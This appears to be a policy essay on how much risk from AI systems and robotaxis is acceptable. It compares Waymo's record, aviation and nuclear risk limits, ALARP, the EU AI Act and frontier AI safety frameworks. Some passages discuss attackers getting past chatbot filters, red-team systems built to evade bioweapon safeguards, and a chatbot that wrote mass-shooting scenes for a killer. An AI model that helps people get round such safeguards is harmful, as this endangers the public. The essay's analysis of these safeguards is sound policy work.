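Their first objection is that total harm can fall while some people face more danger. They list road workers among the groups who should not have to bear extra risk to make others safer. Waymo's record resolves this objection for pedestrians, but the evidence for freeway crews is missing. Human drivers also crash into work zones, killing hundreds of people in them each year in the United States, though most of the dead are motorists. To know whether Waymo puts crews in more danger, researchers would need to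 know how often human drivers enter closed lanes per mile, but Waymo's benchmark counts only crashes.

Koopman and Widen also argue that a good record shouldn't excuse negligent driving. A person who saves 1,000 lives, they write, "does not get a coupon for one free homicide". A driver who tried to pass a highway patrol traffic break on the shoulder would expect a ticket, even after 40 years of careful driving. This is a strong argument for making Waymo pay for the harm its cars do and fix the behaviour that led to it, but a weaker one for removing the cars. A court judges one incident, while a regulator's decision affects millions of future trips. If the regulator replaces the cars with human drivers who crash more, there will also be more negligent driving. Koopman and Widen ask for "vanishingly small" amounts of negligent driving rather than perfection.

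Their most persuasive objection is that an average can hide a specific defect that the company could repair. They imagine a fleet that halves road deaths but whose only victims are children getting on or off school buses. Waymo has had a mild version of this. On 22 September 2025 one of its cars slowed to 5 miles per hour for a school bus, then drove on before the bus had folded away its stop arm, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*. The recall covered only software released from 20 August that year, which suggests an update introduced the fault. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another defect, in which cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane but not stop.

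Neither fault would noticeably change an average over hundreds of millions of miles, but both were clear defects worth fixing. Koopman and Widen explain that the American regulator, NHTSA, already usually looks for an unreasonable risk in a particular feature rather than asking whether the whole vehicle is safer than a human driver.

Past averages are also a poor guide to failures that affect every car at once. Even in a fleet with an excellent record, a bad software update could cause dozens of severe crashes before the company withdrew it.

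### What delay costs

The best reply to Koopman and Widen is that people also die while regulators wait for a better car. When its cars were driving more than four million miles a week, Waymo estimated that they prevented about one serious-injury crash every eight days. By that estimate, if a regulator took the cars off every road for a year and average human drivers covered the same miles on the same streets, there would be about 45 more such crashes. A defect would have to be very dangerous to justify a ban like that.

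California's order is much narrower. How much harm a freeway pause causes is unknown, but a rough estimate shows what it depends on. Suppose that:

- Waymo's cars would drive 400,000 miles a week on freeways
- human drivers have 0.05 serious-injury crashes per million freeway miles, about a quarter of their city-street rate
- Waymo's cars would have half as many, leaving closed lanes aside
- human drivers on the same freeways replace every lost mile.

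The pause would then cause 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.01 extra serious crashes a week, or roughly one every two years. Waymo's cars were in 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days to 9 November, or about 1.9 a week. The pause prevents more harm than it causes if more than about one in 190 of those incidents would seriously injure someone. If the freeway mileage and the human crash rate were both twice as high, the break-even point would be about one in 48.

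Nobody knows how likely such an incident is to end in a collision. The probability could be tiny, because much of a closed lane may be empty, but 11 incidents without a collision are too few to show that. By the same reasoning as in the calculation for deaths, they are compatible with a collision in nearly one incident in four. Given that uncertainty, and with city rides continuing, California's restriction looks reasonable. It would become harder to defend if it lasted for years after Waymo had a working fix.

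Delay could also hold back improvement. A RAND study by Kalra and Groves (2017) modelled both releasing cars slightly safer than human drivers and waiting for nearly perfect ones, and found that early release would prevent more harm. Koopman and Widen object that early release endangers people on the road today for the sake of future road users, who may never benefit. They cite the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018. The argument that release helps the cars improve is also weaker for Waymo's freeway service, because the company can keep testing there with a specialist at the wheel.

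### Britain's careful and competent driver

The United Kingdom has set a higher standard than the average driver. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, ministers must publish safety principles aimed at making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. The principles must also aim to make Britain's roads safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. British law already uses similar wording for human drivers, defining careless driving as driving that falls below the standard expected of a competent and careful driver.

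This standard leaves out the drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers who make the average easier to beat. That seems right, because nobody would accept a taxi driver who was only better than an average that includes drunk drivers. But the standard is hard to measure, since no one records how many miles careful drivers cover. Waymo tests its software against a model of an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger, but it can't turn that model into a real-world crash rate.

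Judging by its figures for city driving, Waymo would probably meet a standard based on careful drivers. Its cars have injury crashes at about 18% of the average driver's rate, so careful drivers would have to be more than five times as safe as average to match them. If careful drivers had half the average rate, Waymo's would still be about 64% lower than theirs.

The freeway incidents are harder to judge by the British standard. A careful and competent driver doesn't normally steer into a closed lane or try to overtake a police roadblock, but even good drivers occasionally make a bad mistake. Because the Act compares levels of safety, one could argue that rare lapses don't matter if the total is low enough. A regulator could answer that a competent driver learns from a mistake, whereas Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again months after a recall meant to prevent it.

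## Ways of setting an acceptable level of risk

Britain's rule for driverless cars compares them with a human driver. A nuclear reactor has no human counterpart, and it is hard to say what a chatbot's would be. Regulators of older technologies have therefore also used other methods. Some set a numerical limit on risk, some weigh the cost of a safety measure against the lives it should save, and some require companies to keep reducing a risk until the next reduction would cost far more than it is worth.

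### Fixed numerical limits

To apply a fixed numerical limit, an analyst estimates how often a specified harm will happen, usually from failure records and models of how accidents unfold. The analyst then compares the estimate with the limit, which was chosen in advance, and the result is a pass or a fail.

According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration wants failures that would prevent "continued safe flight and landing" to have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight hour. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) converts this to one catastrophic event in 114,155 plane-years, assuming that a plane flies continuously. An airliner that flies 3,000 hours a year would take about 333,000 years to fly a billion hours.

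Engineers apply this figure separately to each kind of catastrophic failure in an aircraft's systems, so it isn't a limit on all crashes, and it doesn't cover ordinary pilot error. The traditional reasoning starts from a goal of at most one catastrophe from all system failures in ten million flight hours, then divides that allowance among an assumed 100 kinds of failure. If every kind occurred right at the limit, a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year would have each one about once in 20 years, for a total of five catastrophes a year.

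Nuclear limits are just as easy to misread. Koessler and colleagues give the British limits "per plant-year", and Ziosi and colleagues repeat the phrase, but the Office for Nuclear Regulation's limits apply to the yearly risk of death to one person outside a nuclear site, added up over every accident that could happen there. The regulator treats a risk above 1 in 10,000 as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. The American regulator counts damaged reactors and radioactive releases instead, as Behrens and Özcan explain in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*.

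| Limit | What it restricts | Measured per |
|---|---|---|
| US aviation: 1 in 1 billion | One kind of failure that prevents safe flight and landing | Flight hour |
| US nuclear: 1 in 10,000 | Damage to a reactor's core | Reactor-year |
| US nuclear: 1 in 1 million | A large release of radioactive material | Reactor-year |
| UK nuclear: 1 in 10,000 (upper) and 1 in 1 million (lower) | Death of one person off the site, from all accidents there | Year |

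Britain and the United States both use the figure of 1 in 10,000, but in Britain it refers to a person's death and in the United States to reactor damage that may hurt nobody. Anyone who borrows either limit for AI has to apply it to the same kind of event.

A fixed limit is easy to state and hard for a company to reinterpret after the fact, but it also tempts companies to adjust the risk estimate instead of making the machine safer. ONR warns its inspectors not to be drawn into arguments over small refinements that would bring an estimate just under a target, because a slightly different estimate doesn't make an unsafe plant safe. The limit alone also doesn't show why someone chose one in a million rather than one in 100,000.

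### Comparison with risks people already accept

One way to set an acceptable level of risk is to look at the risks people already accept. In a 1969 article in *Science*, the American engineer Chauncey Starr used death statistics to calculate the risk per hour of exposure to activities such as driving, flying and hunting, then compared it with an estimate of each activity's benefit in money. This gave a rough guide to how much risk the public would accept from a new technology. Starr concluded that people accept risks about 1,000 times as great when they choose them as when others impose them, and that the acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so an activity with twice the benefit could carry about eight times the risk.

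The main objections came from Baruch Fischhoff and colleagues, who argued in their 1981 book *Acceptable Risk* that people accept options, not risks. A woman who drives to work because there is no train has not approved the road death rate, and she might find it unacceptable if she had another way to travel. Starr's method also assumes that people knew the risks they were taking and that past arrangements were fair. In an earlier survey by some of the same researchers, participants thought the current risks of many activities were too high.

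Regulators have used the method anyway. American nuclear regulators compared their industry with coal, its main competitor, and European transport regulators have a principle that a new system must be at least as safe overall as the existing one. Comparing robotaxis with human drivers applies the same idea. For chatbots, the result depends on which comparison the analyst picks. A chatbot that talks to a suicidal user might look dangerous compared with a psychiatrist, which many users don't have, and safe compared with an internet forum.

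A quicker version is to copy another regulator's number, which Koessler and colleagues believe most regulators have done. Many limit an individual's risk of death to one in a million a year. If they copied that number from one another, their agreement is weak evidence that it is right. They agree much less about disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and industry.

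### Cost-benefit analysis

Cost-benefit analysis starts from a particular safety measure instead of a total level of risk. The analyst needs to know what the measure costs, how many deaths it is expected to prevent and what monetary value to place on preventing each death.

That last amount is the value of a statistical life, which analysts derive from what people pay for small reductions in risk. Suppose that each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to lower their own risk of death by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million, and on average one fewer of them would die:

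value of a statistical life = $100 ÷ (1/100,000) = $10 million

American agencies have used values of roughly this size. Such a value describes how people trade money against small risks when they don't know who will die. It isn't the price of a person, since hardly anybody would agree to die for $10 million.

Suppose a company could spend $30 million a year on a safety measure that would prevent two deaths a year. The benefit is $20 million, so the measure fails the cost-benefit test. If the measure cost $15 million a year, the company should adopt it. The acceptable risk is whatever remains after the company has adopted every measure that passes this test.

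Cost-benefit analysis forces people to state trade-offs they might prefer to leave vague, and it stops a regulator from spending heavily on one danger while neglecting a cheaper way to save more lives. But the total doesn't show who pays and who dies. A slight saving of time for a million passengers could outweigh the lives of two road workers. Rich people are also willing to pay more than poor people for the same reduction in risk, so an analyst who valued safety by what each group would pay would protect the rich more. Most agencies avoid this by using one average value for everyone, which is a moral decision too.

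Benefits are harder to count for AI. Maritime regulators worked out how much benefit should justify one death by looking at aviation, where they measured benefit by airlines' revenue. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would miss many of AI's benefits, such as scientific advances. It would also miss most of what a free chatbot does for someone who can't afford a lawyer. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis poorly suited to decisions about the most advanced AI, because so much is uncertain and many of the harms are hard to price.

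### As low as reasonably practicable

British safety law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", which engineers usually call "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The test is deliberately weighted towards spending on safety, because an employer can refuse a further measure only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the money, time or trouble it would take and the risk it would remove.

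ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024) describes how this works for nuclear sites. The operator first adopts established good practice. It then lists the further measures it could take and adopts each one unless it can show gross disproportion. The result is a list of measures and reasons, not a number. Neither the courts nor ONR has fixed how much disproportion counts as gross, but for high risks ONR starts from a factor of ten. With that factor, the company in the example above would have to adopt the $30 million measure, because its cost is well below ten times the $20 million benefit. It could refuse the same measure if it cost $500 million.

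British regulators combine ALARP with the two numerical limits. The Health and Safety Executive issued guidelines on tolerable risk (HSE, 1988) after the head of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station recommended them. Under the resulting framework, regulators will not normally allow a risk above the upper limit. Between the limits, a risk is tolerable if the operator has made it ALARP. Below the lower limit, inspectors usually turn their attention elsewhere, but the operator must still make any reasonably practicable improvement. ONR calls a risk tolerable if people live with it for some benefit and expect others to keep reducing it, and acceptable if they are prepared to take it as it is.

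Most of the numerical limits are policy, not law. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can let a site operate above an upper limit if no reasonably practicable alternative exists, because a store full of radioactive waste can't be switched off. A chatbot company could rarely justify exceeding a limit this way, since it can usually switch its system off.

Critics cited by Koessler and colleagues say that ALARP is vague, encourages excessive caution and stifles innovation. It is vague, but it has an advantage for AI. An inspector who doesn't know a chatbot's total risk can still ask why the company hasn't hired more people to review threats, and the company would have to give a better reason than its own belief that it is safe enough.

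ALARP works less well when people outside the company bear the burden. Making a nuclear operator spend ten times the value of a safety benefit is hard on the operator, but it can be fair to the neighbours. Suppose a chatbot company can make killings slightly less likely by reading more private messages and reporting more harmless users to the police. Those users would bear most of the burden. A rule that counts safety ten times as heavily as their privacy would set a very low threshold for police referrals, and a regulator would need a separate argument for imposing that on them.

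### One person's risk and everybody's

Suppose that a chatbot adds a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each of its 1.2 billion users. For one person, that is a very small risk. Across all users, it comes to

1,200,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1,200 deaths a year

No individual user would have much reason to stop using the chatbot. Nobody would notice the deaths in ordinary mortality statistics, because several million people in any population of 1.2 billion die each year. Yet few governments would ignore a product they knew killed 1,200 people a year.

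Individual risk is the chance of harm to one exposed person, and societal risk is the total harm expected across everyone exposed. The same individual risk can produce very different totals. If 50,000 people lived near a nuclear site and each faced a one-in-a-million risk of death per year, the site would cause about one death every 20 years. To keep the chatbot's total to 12 deaths a year, its makers would have to reduce each user's annual risk to one in 100 million.

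A company could meet a limit on total deaths while leaving a few people in great danger. The 12 deaths could all be among 1,000 users with psychosis, who would then face a yearly risk of more than 1 in 100. A regulator therefore needs both an individual limit, to protect the people most at risk, and a societal limit, to keep small risks from adding up to a large number of deaths.

Regulators also use "societal risk" in a narrower sense, to mean the chance that one event kills many people. A one-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1.2 million people also averages 1,200 deaths a year, but most people would find it far more frightening than 1,200 separate deaths. ONR's target for accidents that kill 100 or more people has an upper limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole site and a lower limit of 1 in 10 million.

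These limits are stricter than they may look. If a site is at the upper limit and its worst accident would kill 100 people, that accident causes an average of 0.001 deaths a year. Ten neighbours at the upper limit for individual risk, 1 in 10,000 a year, give the same average. So a few dozen neighbours at the individual limit could account for more expected deaths than a large accident at its own limit.

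Large accidents may deserve stricter limits because they do damage that a death count leaves out. They can overwhelm hospitals, empty towns and make land unusable, and ONR uses the 100-death target partly as a stand-in for such effects. Estimates of very rare disasters are also less reliable, so a safety margin makes sense. The objection is that each victim loses as much in a small accident as in a large one. If a regulator spends money to prevent 100 deaths in one disaster when the same money could have prevented 150 separate deaths, 50 more people die. That may be justified when the disaster would destroy a city or a country's institutions, but dread of large accidents seems a poor reason by itself.

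AI systems can cause both scattered harms and single disasters. Bad replies to users in crisis cause separate tragedies in many places, and the link between them may go unnoticed. A faulty update to a fleet of cars, or a chatbot that helps someone make a biological weapon, could hurt many people at once.

### Measurements and value judgements in a limit

Engineers can measure how often a pump fails, which way the wind usually blows and how radiation affects the body. ONR can use those measurements to judge whether a site is likely to meet its target for large accidents, but not to determine what the target should be or even what to count.

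Analysts estimate deaths from a large release by adding up the effects over 100 years, and they include only people in the United Kingdom. A death in Ireland from the same cloud would not count towards the target. Under its general framework, ONR also tolerates a risk of up to 1 in 1,000 a year for workers, ten times the upper limit for the public. Workers are paid and trained, and they chose the job, but no measurement can show that these facts justify a factor of ten.

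Some value judgements are easy to miss because they are made while measuring the risk. When the evidence is uncertain, an analyst can use the most likely figure or a deliberately pessimistic one. ONR asks for pessimistic assumptions in some analyses and best estimates in others. The choice depends on whether overestimating or underestimating the risk would be worse, which data can't settle.

A limit of 12 deaths a year for a chatbot would raise similar questions. Someone would have to decide whether to count only users or also the people they attack, whether to count a suicide when the chatbot was one influence among several, and whether lives saved can offset lives lost. If the chatbot talked 3,000 people out of suicide and contributed to the deaths of 1,200 others, it would have prevented many more deaths than it contributed to, but the families of the 1,200 would still have a complaint.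 Better research could make these numbers more accurate, but it would not show whether the company may subtract one from the other.

### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

AI developers mostly avoid risk thresholds, which are stated limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, such as a maximum yearly chance of a cyberattack that causes $1 billion of damage. They prefer capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability that require a developer to add stronger safeguards, such as the ability to give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. They prefer these because they can test what a model can do, while its risk also depends on who uses it, what they want and how well society can defend itself.

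Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, a step-by-step account of how a capability could lead to harm, and uses it to find the level of capability at which the risk would become too great. The company relies mainly on this capability threshold in daily decisions.

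Suppose that society will accept an AI model that adds at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack. Suppose also that experts think there is a 2% chance each year that some group will attempt one, and that without AI the attempt would succeed 1% of the time.

- If the model raises the chance of success from 1% to 1.5%, it adds 0.02 × 0.005 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. That level of help becomes the capability threshold.
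- If the model raises the chance of success to 3%, it adds 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 4 in 10,000. The company must then have safeguards that remove at least three quarters of the added risk.

Campos and colleagues describe the same relationship in general terms. Once a company knows how much risk is tolerable and how capable its model is, it can work out how strong the safeguards must be.

The example also shows how much depends on guesses. If the chance of an attempt were 10% instead of 2%, the model could raise the chance of success by only 0.1 percentage points before it reached the limit. For this reason, Koessler and colleagues would let risk thresholds inform decisions but not dictate them until the estimates improve. They also worry that companies would produce conveniently low estimates. They still favor setting a risk threshold because a company that releases a model accepts some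 level of risk whether or not it states that level.

A capability threshold set without a risk model may be too strict if nobody who wants to do harm could get access to the AI model, or too loose if many such people could. It can also miss harms that require no advanced capability. ChatGPT didn't need expert knowledge to write scenes of a mass shooting for the Tumbler Ridge killer, and testing its skill in biology would not have revealed that danger. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that tests of a model's performance may not reveal discrimination and other violations of rights.

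### Why AI is harder to assess than a reactor

Part of the problem is that there are few past failures to learn from. Three years without a certain kind of catastrophe would still be compatible with a true rate of about one a year, by the formula the previous section applied to road deaths. Analysts can ask experts to estimate the rate, but the experts have seen no more catastrophes than anyone else. The evidence is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which hold the intelligence about terrorists and criminals.

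More data won't solve the problem of deliberate misuse, because attackers look for whatever a filter misses. If a filter blocks 99% of harmful requests in a test, attackers may soon all be using the kinds that got through. ONR does not apply its numerical framework to sabotage and theft, because an "intelligent adversary" acts according to a plan that statistics can't capture. Instead, it assesses in words the threats, the attractiveness and weakness of possible targets, and the possible consequences. AI companies should be cautious about any precise figure for the risk of misuse if a nuclear regulator with decades of experience of numerical limits won't apply them to attacks. Numbers suit driverless cars better, because most of their crashes are accidents.

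AI systems also change between assessments. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that a system's performance can deteriorate when conditions around it change, even if the software stays the same, and recommends continuous checks after release. Companies also alter the software, and may replace their main model several times in a year, whereas a nuclear operator's periodic safety review looks at least ten years ahead. Users can make an existing model more capable by connecting it to better tools. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for a safety margin to allow for such changes, but Ziosi and colleagues report that companies' own frameworks often omit it.

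#### A baseline that keeps rising

An estimate of marginal risk depends on what the analyst thinks would exist without the AI system. Developers have compared new models with human experts, the world before such AI existed, their own earlier models and their rivals' models. With the last two comparisons, the total risk can grow even though every release looks safe.

Suppose the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack is 1 in 10,000, and companies may release any model that adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the current risk. The first model adds the full amount and passes. The next company includes the first model in its baseline, and its own model adds the same amount and also passes. After ten such releases the risk has doubled to 2 in 10,000, and nobody has broken the rule. Ziosi and colleagues cite a source that describes this as a "boiling frog" dynamic.

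A company deciding alone may well be right to use rivals' models as the baseline. If a criminal can already get the same help elsewhere, a company that withholds its model protects almost nobody and deprives honest users of something useful. But when every company reasons this way, each treats the others' risks as fixed while helping to raise them. Koessler and colleagues warn that companies could behave recklessly partly because they expect their competitors to do so.

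Measuring risk against a fixed baseline, such as the world before chatbots, would reveal growth in the total, but it would also hold a new company responsible for risks that earlier ones created and that it can't remove. Nuclear regulation suggests a better arrangement. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) limits the risk from a whole site, and its targets for a single facility imply about a tenth of that risk, which leaves room for the other facilities. No authority divides an allowance among AI companies in this way. This would be harder because companies in different countries add to the same risk, but without some limit on the total, regulators can't tell from marginal risk whether the public is becoming less safe.

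### The meaning of "acceptable" in the EU's AI Act

Article 9 of the EU's AI Act puts some of these ideas into law. It requires risk management for "high-risk" AI systems, a category that includes many systems used in hiring, education, essential services and policing, but doesn't automatically include general chatbots. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the Act required developers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible" through design, and required the residual risk to be "judged acceptable".

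Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) argue in *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act* that this standard was unworkable. A developer can always run another test or add another check, so "as far as possible" sets no stopping point. The Commission had interpreted the same phrase in medical device rules as leaving no room for economic considerations. The bodies that certify devices then complained that they no longer knew when a product was safe enough to sell. Some consultants advised manufacturers to keep their cost calculations in a separate document, so companies still weighed cost against safety, but out of sight of regulators and patients.

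The European Parliament proposed that risks be "reasonably judged to be acceptable" and reduced "as far as technically feasible", with experts and outside stakeholders involved where relevant. Fraser and Bello y Villarino preferred this version because the word "reasonably" would let developers consider how likely and severe a harm is, what a precaution costs and how much it would reduce the system's usefulness. Their example was an electrical surgical tool, which a manufacturer could make safer by turning the power down until it no longer worked. They also suggested ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") as a compromise, since it allows for cost but gives more weight to safety.

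Fraser and Bello y Villarino take seriously the argument for a strict phrase like "as far as possible". Judging whether a risk is reasonable requires somebody to decide how much people's rights and safety are worth, and a company has an interest in setting that value low. Strict wording at least lets careless developers know that regulators won't be lenient. Their reply is that someone still has to make the value judgement, and strict wording leaves it to technical standards bodies and to whatever the industry currently regards as good practice, neither of which has much claim to speak for the public.

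The final Act, adopted in 2024, is a compromise. Article 9(5) requires that the remaining risk from each hazard, and the overall remaining risk, "is judged to be acceptable". The Act keeps the Parliament's phrase "technically feasible" but drops "reasonably" from the judgement. Article 9(3) still limits the duty to risks that developers can reasonably reduce or eliminate through design or technical information.

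This leaves the question of cost open. The earlier example, a measure that would cost $500 million a year and prevent two deaths, fails a cost-benefit test, and ALARP with a factor of ten would excuse the company from adopting it. But the measure is technically feasible, so a regulator could read Article 9(5) as requiring it. The company could answer that a reduction at that price isn't reasonable under Article 9(3).

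The final wording also leaves out the Parliament's reference to experts and outside stakeholders, and it doesn't specify who must find the risk acceptable. For most high-risk systems, the developer checks its own compliance before sale, so the company that wants to sell the product will usually judge the risk first.

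## Decisions left to the companies

Developers of the most advanced chatbots judge their own systems and write many of the rules for doing so. They publish these rules in safety frameworks, which set out how a company assesses severe risks and when it will add safeguards or withhold a model. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define the point at which a severe risk becomes intolerable (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

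### From a test to a release

The current version of Anthropic's framework, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), took effect on 8 July and contains two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2.

| Threshold | What the model can do | What Anthropic plans to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use a known type of weapon | Filter requests, vet users who need exemptions, pay outsiders to find weaknesses, protect the model from theft |
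| CB-2 | Replace the rare specialist whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon | Apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of request, and advise policymakers on detecting the threat |

CB-2 concerns weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic uses "rare" to mean that perhaps a few hundred such specialists exist. Anthropic compares a team using the new model with a team that has only the AI of 2023, so the baseline doesn't rise with each release.

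Anthropic tests several versions of a model during training, including one without the usual safety training, because a model that refuses to answer can look less capable than it is. It describes these tests most fully for Mythos 5.1, which it later used as a comparison for Claude Opus 5.5. Experts tried to plan catastrophic attacks with Mythos 5.1 and scored its help from 0 to 4. The biologists' median score was 2, meaning the model saved an expert meaningful time. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. None of the experts rated it as comparable to a world-leading expert.

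A harmless exercise produced more worrying evidence. Five biologists, each paired with someone skilled at using chatbots, had 16 hours to plan how to protect crops from an engineered fungus. Two teams included specialists in plant disease. Anthropic reports that the graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the others, and that the best team of generalists beat a specialist team on every measure. This bears directly on CB-2, which is about replacing scarce expertise. But the specialists did slightly better overall, partly because they noticed technical problems that the model missed.

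Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, giving more weight to the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, overconfidence and mistakes that only an expert would catch. Five teams are too few to settle the matter, and the company acknowledged some uncertainty. It was also unsure whether the model had reached CB-1, but treated it as if it had.

Anthropic relied on this earlier decision when it assessed Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. It found that the new model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2, so it treated Opus 5.5 as having reached only CB-1.

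Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 seven weeks later, again after judging that it fell short of CB-2. Graders estimated that teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their work without Mythos 5.2, compared with 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. But no team's plan had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes these results and agrees with Anthropic's decision, but asks what higher number would have changed it. Without an answer, outsiders can't tell whether the next model will be close to the threshold.

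#### Safeguards and sign-off

Anthropic applied to Opus 5.5 the expanded biology safeguards it had built for Fable 5, which also restrict some legitimate research that others could misuse. It kept its two-tier arrangement for the next model, with Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations and Fable 5.2 for everyone else, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

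Anthropic was therefore already doing much of what it plans to do at CB-2, so declaring that a model had crossed the threshold might have changed fairly little. The policy also describes a much higher standard for CB-2, under which even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to steal the model or reliably get around its safeguards. But Anthropic recommends that standard for the whole industry and won't commit to meeting it alone.

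Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the final decision on safeguards and release. If they decided to go ahead, they had to inform the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects most of the board. Neither body had to approve the release, but the board could overrule the executives because it can replace the chief executive. Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 lists later changes to governance and review, so the procedure for Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 may have differed.

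A government can overrule a company's decisions. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026 after an American export-control directive, according to *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an entry in the software company Bike4Mind's archive of system cards.

### Changes after release

A company can change a model's safeguards at any time after release. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that by August 2026 Fable 5 was in use again, and Anthropic had cut its biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives. The filters still stopped work in fields such as virology and toxicology. In September, the company said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons (CBS News, *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*).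 A filter that checks one request at a time can miss a pattern of misuse across several requests, so monitoring after release matters too.

Outsiders can detect some of these changes by asking the same questions repeatedly. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts, some hazardous and some benign. In early November, one Anthropic model's score for answering the benign prompts rose from about 37% to 57%. A scientist who relied on the system card from the model's launch would not have known about the improvement, or about a weakening of the safeguards if one had occurred.

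Anthropic also changes the thresholds themselves. Version 3.3 of its policy, which took effect in May 2026, reworded the CB-2 threshold. It had covered models that could significantly help people develop the most dangerous weapons, but now covers only models that can stand in for scarce experts. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz calls this a weakening and objects to Anthropic describing it as a clarification in its system card.

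The new wording could well have decided the result for Mythos 5.2. A model that saves a skilled team 15 days of work arguably gives significant help, even if it can't replace a world-class specialist. Anthropic chose the narrower test because it considers a shortage of such specialists to be the main barrier to new weapons at present. If that is right, the test focuses on the capability that matters most. But the company could miss an increase in danger if some groups already have the experts and lack only time.

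An earlier change, made in February 2026, was bigger. The first version of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. The company replaced this commitment with plans for itself and more ambitious recommendations for the industry. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its chance to do safety research.

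This is a reasonable argument, but every developer can make it about the others. Anthropic has since shown that it is still willing to hold models back. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. Because the pause is voluntary, Anthropic can also decide when to end it.

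### How twelve frameworks scored

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the research organisation SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies that had made the Seoul commitments. They used 65 weighted criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it organises its decisions.

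Anthropic had the highest score, 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. Cohere had the lowest, 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied, for each criterion, the best provision in any of the 12 frameworks would have scored 54%. The gap suggests that many companies could have made firmer commitments without waiting for new research.

Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without explaining how to measure them. The frameworks also often left unclear who makes the final decision or can veto it. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit, and none committed to a process for finding unforeseen kinds of risk.

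According to Raman and colleagues, the companies had pledged at Seoul to set thresholds with input from a range of trusted actors, and governments made a parallel pledge. When a threshold is vague, it is hard to see what effect that input had.

These scores measure what companies wrote, which may differ from what they do. For example, xAI promised to share test results but released its Grok 4 model without a system card. A company could also have careful procedures that it doesn't publish. SaferAI, whose researchers designed the benchmark, also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Other reviewers, who considered a wider range of evidence, ranked some companies differently. Still, grading the text is fair if a framework is meant to let outsiders hold a company to its commitments.

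Anthropic's score is out of date because Stelling and colleagues assessed version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025. The company published a separate framework for legal compliance that December, and it lists five new versions of the main policy in 2026. The current version might gain points for its required regular risk reports and the planned outside reviews of them, but might lose points for replacing firm commitments with goals.

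Anthropic sets its own safety goals and judges whether it has met them. One goal was to build an internal system that could find ways around the company's biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, though Anthropic ran the comparison itself. This seems to be real progress on safety, and publishing the goal in advance made it easier to check whether the company had met it.

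### The argument over company control

The first argument for letting companies decide is their knowledge of their own models. Anthropic's staff can test a model before anyone else has seen it, remove its safety training to find out what it can really do, and compare it with every earlier version. An outside agency would need similar access and would have to compete with AI companies to hire people with similar skills.

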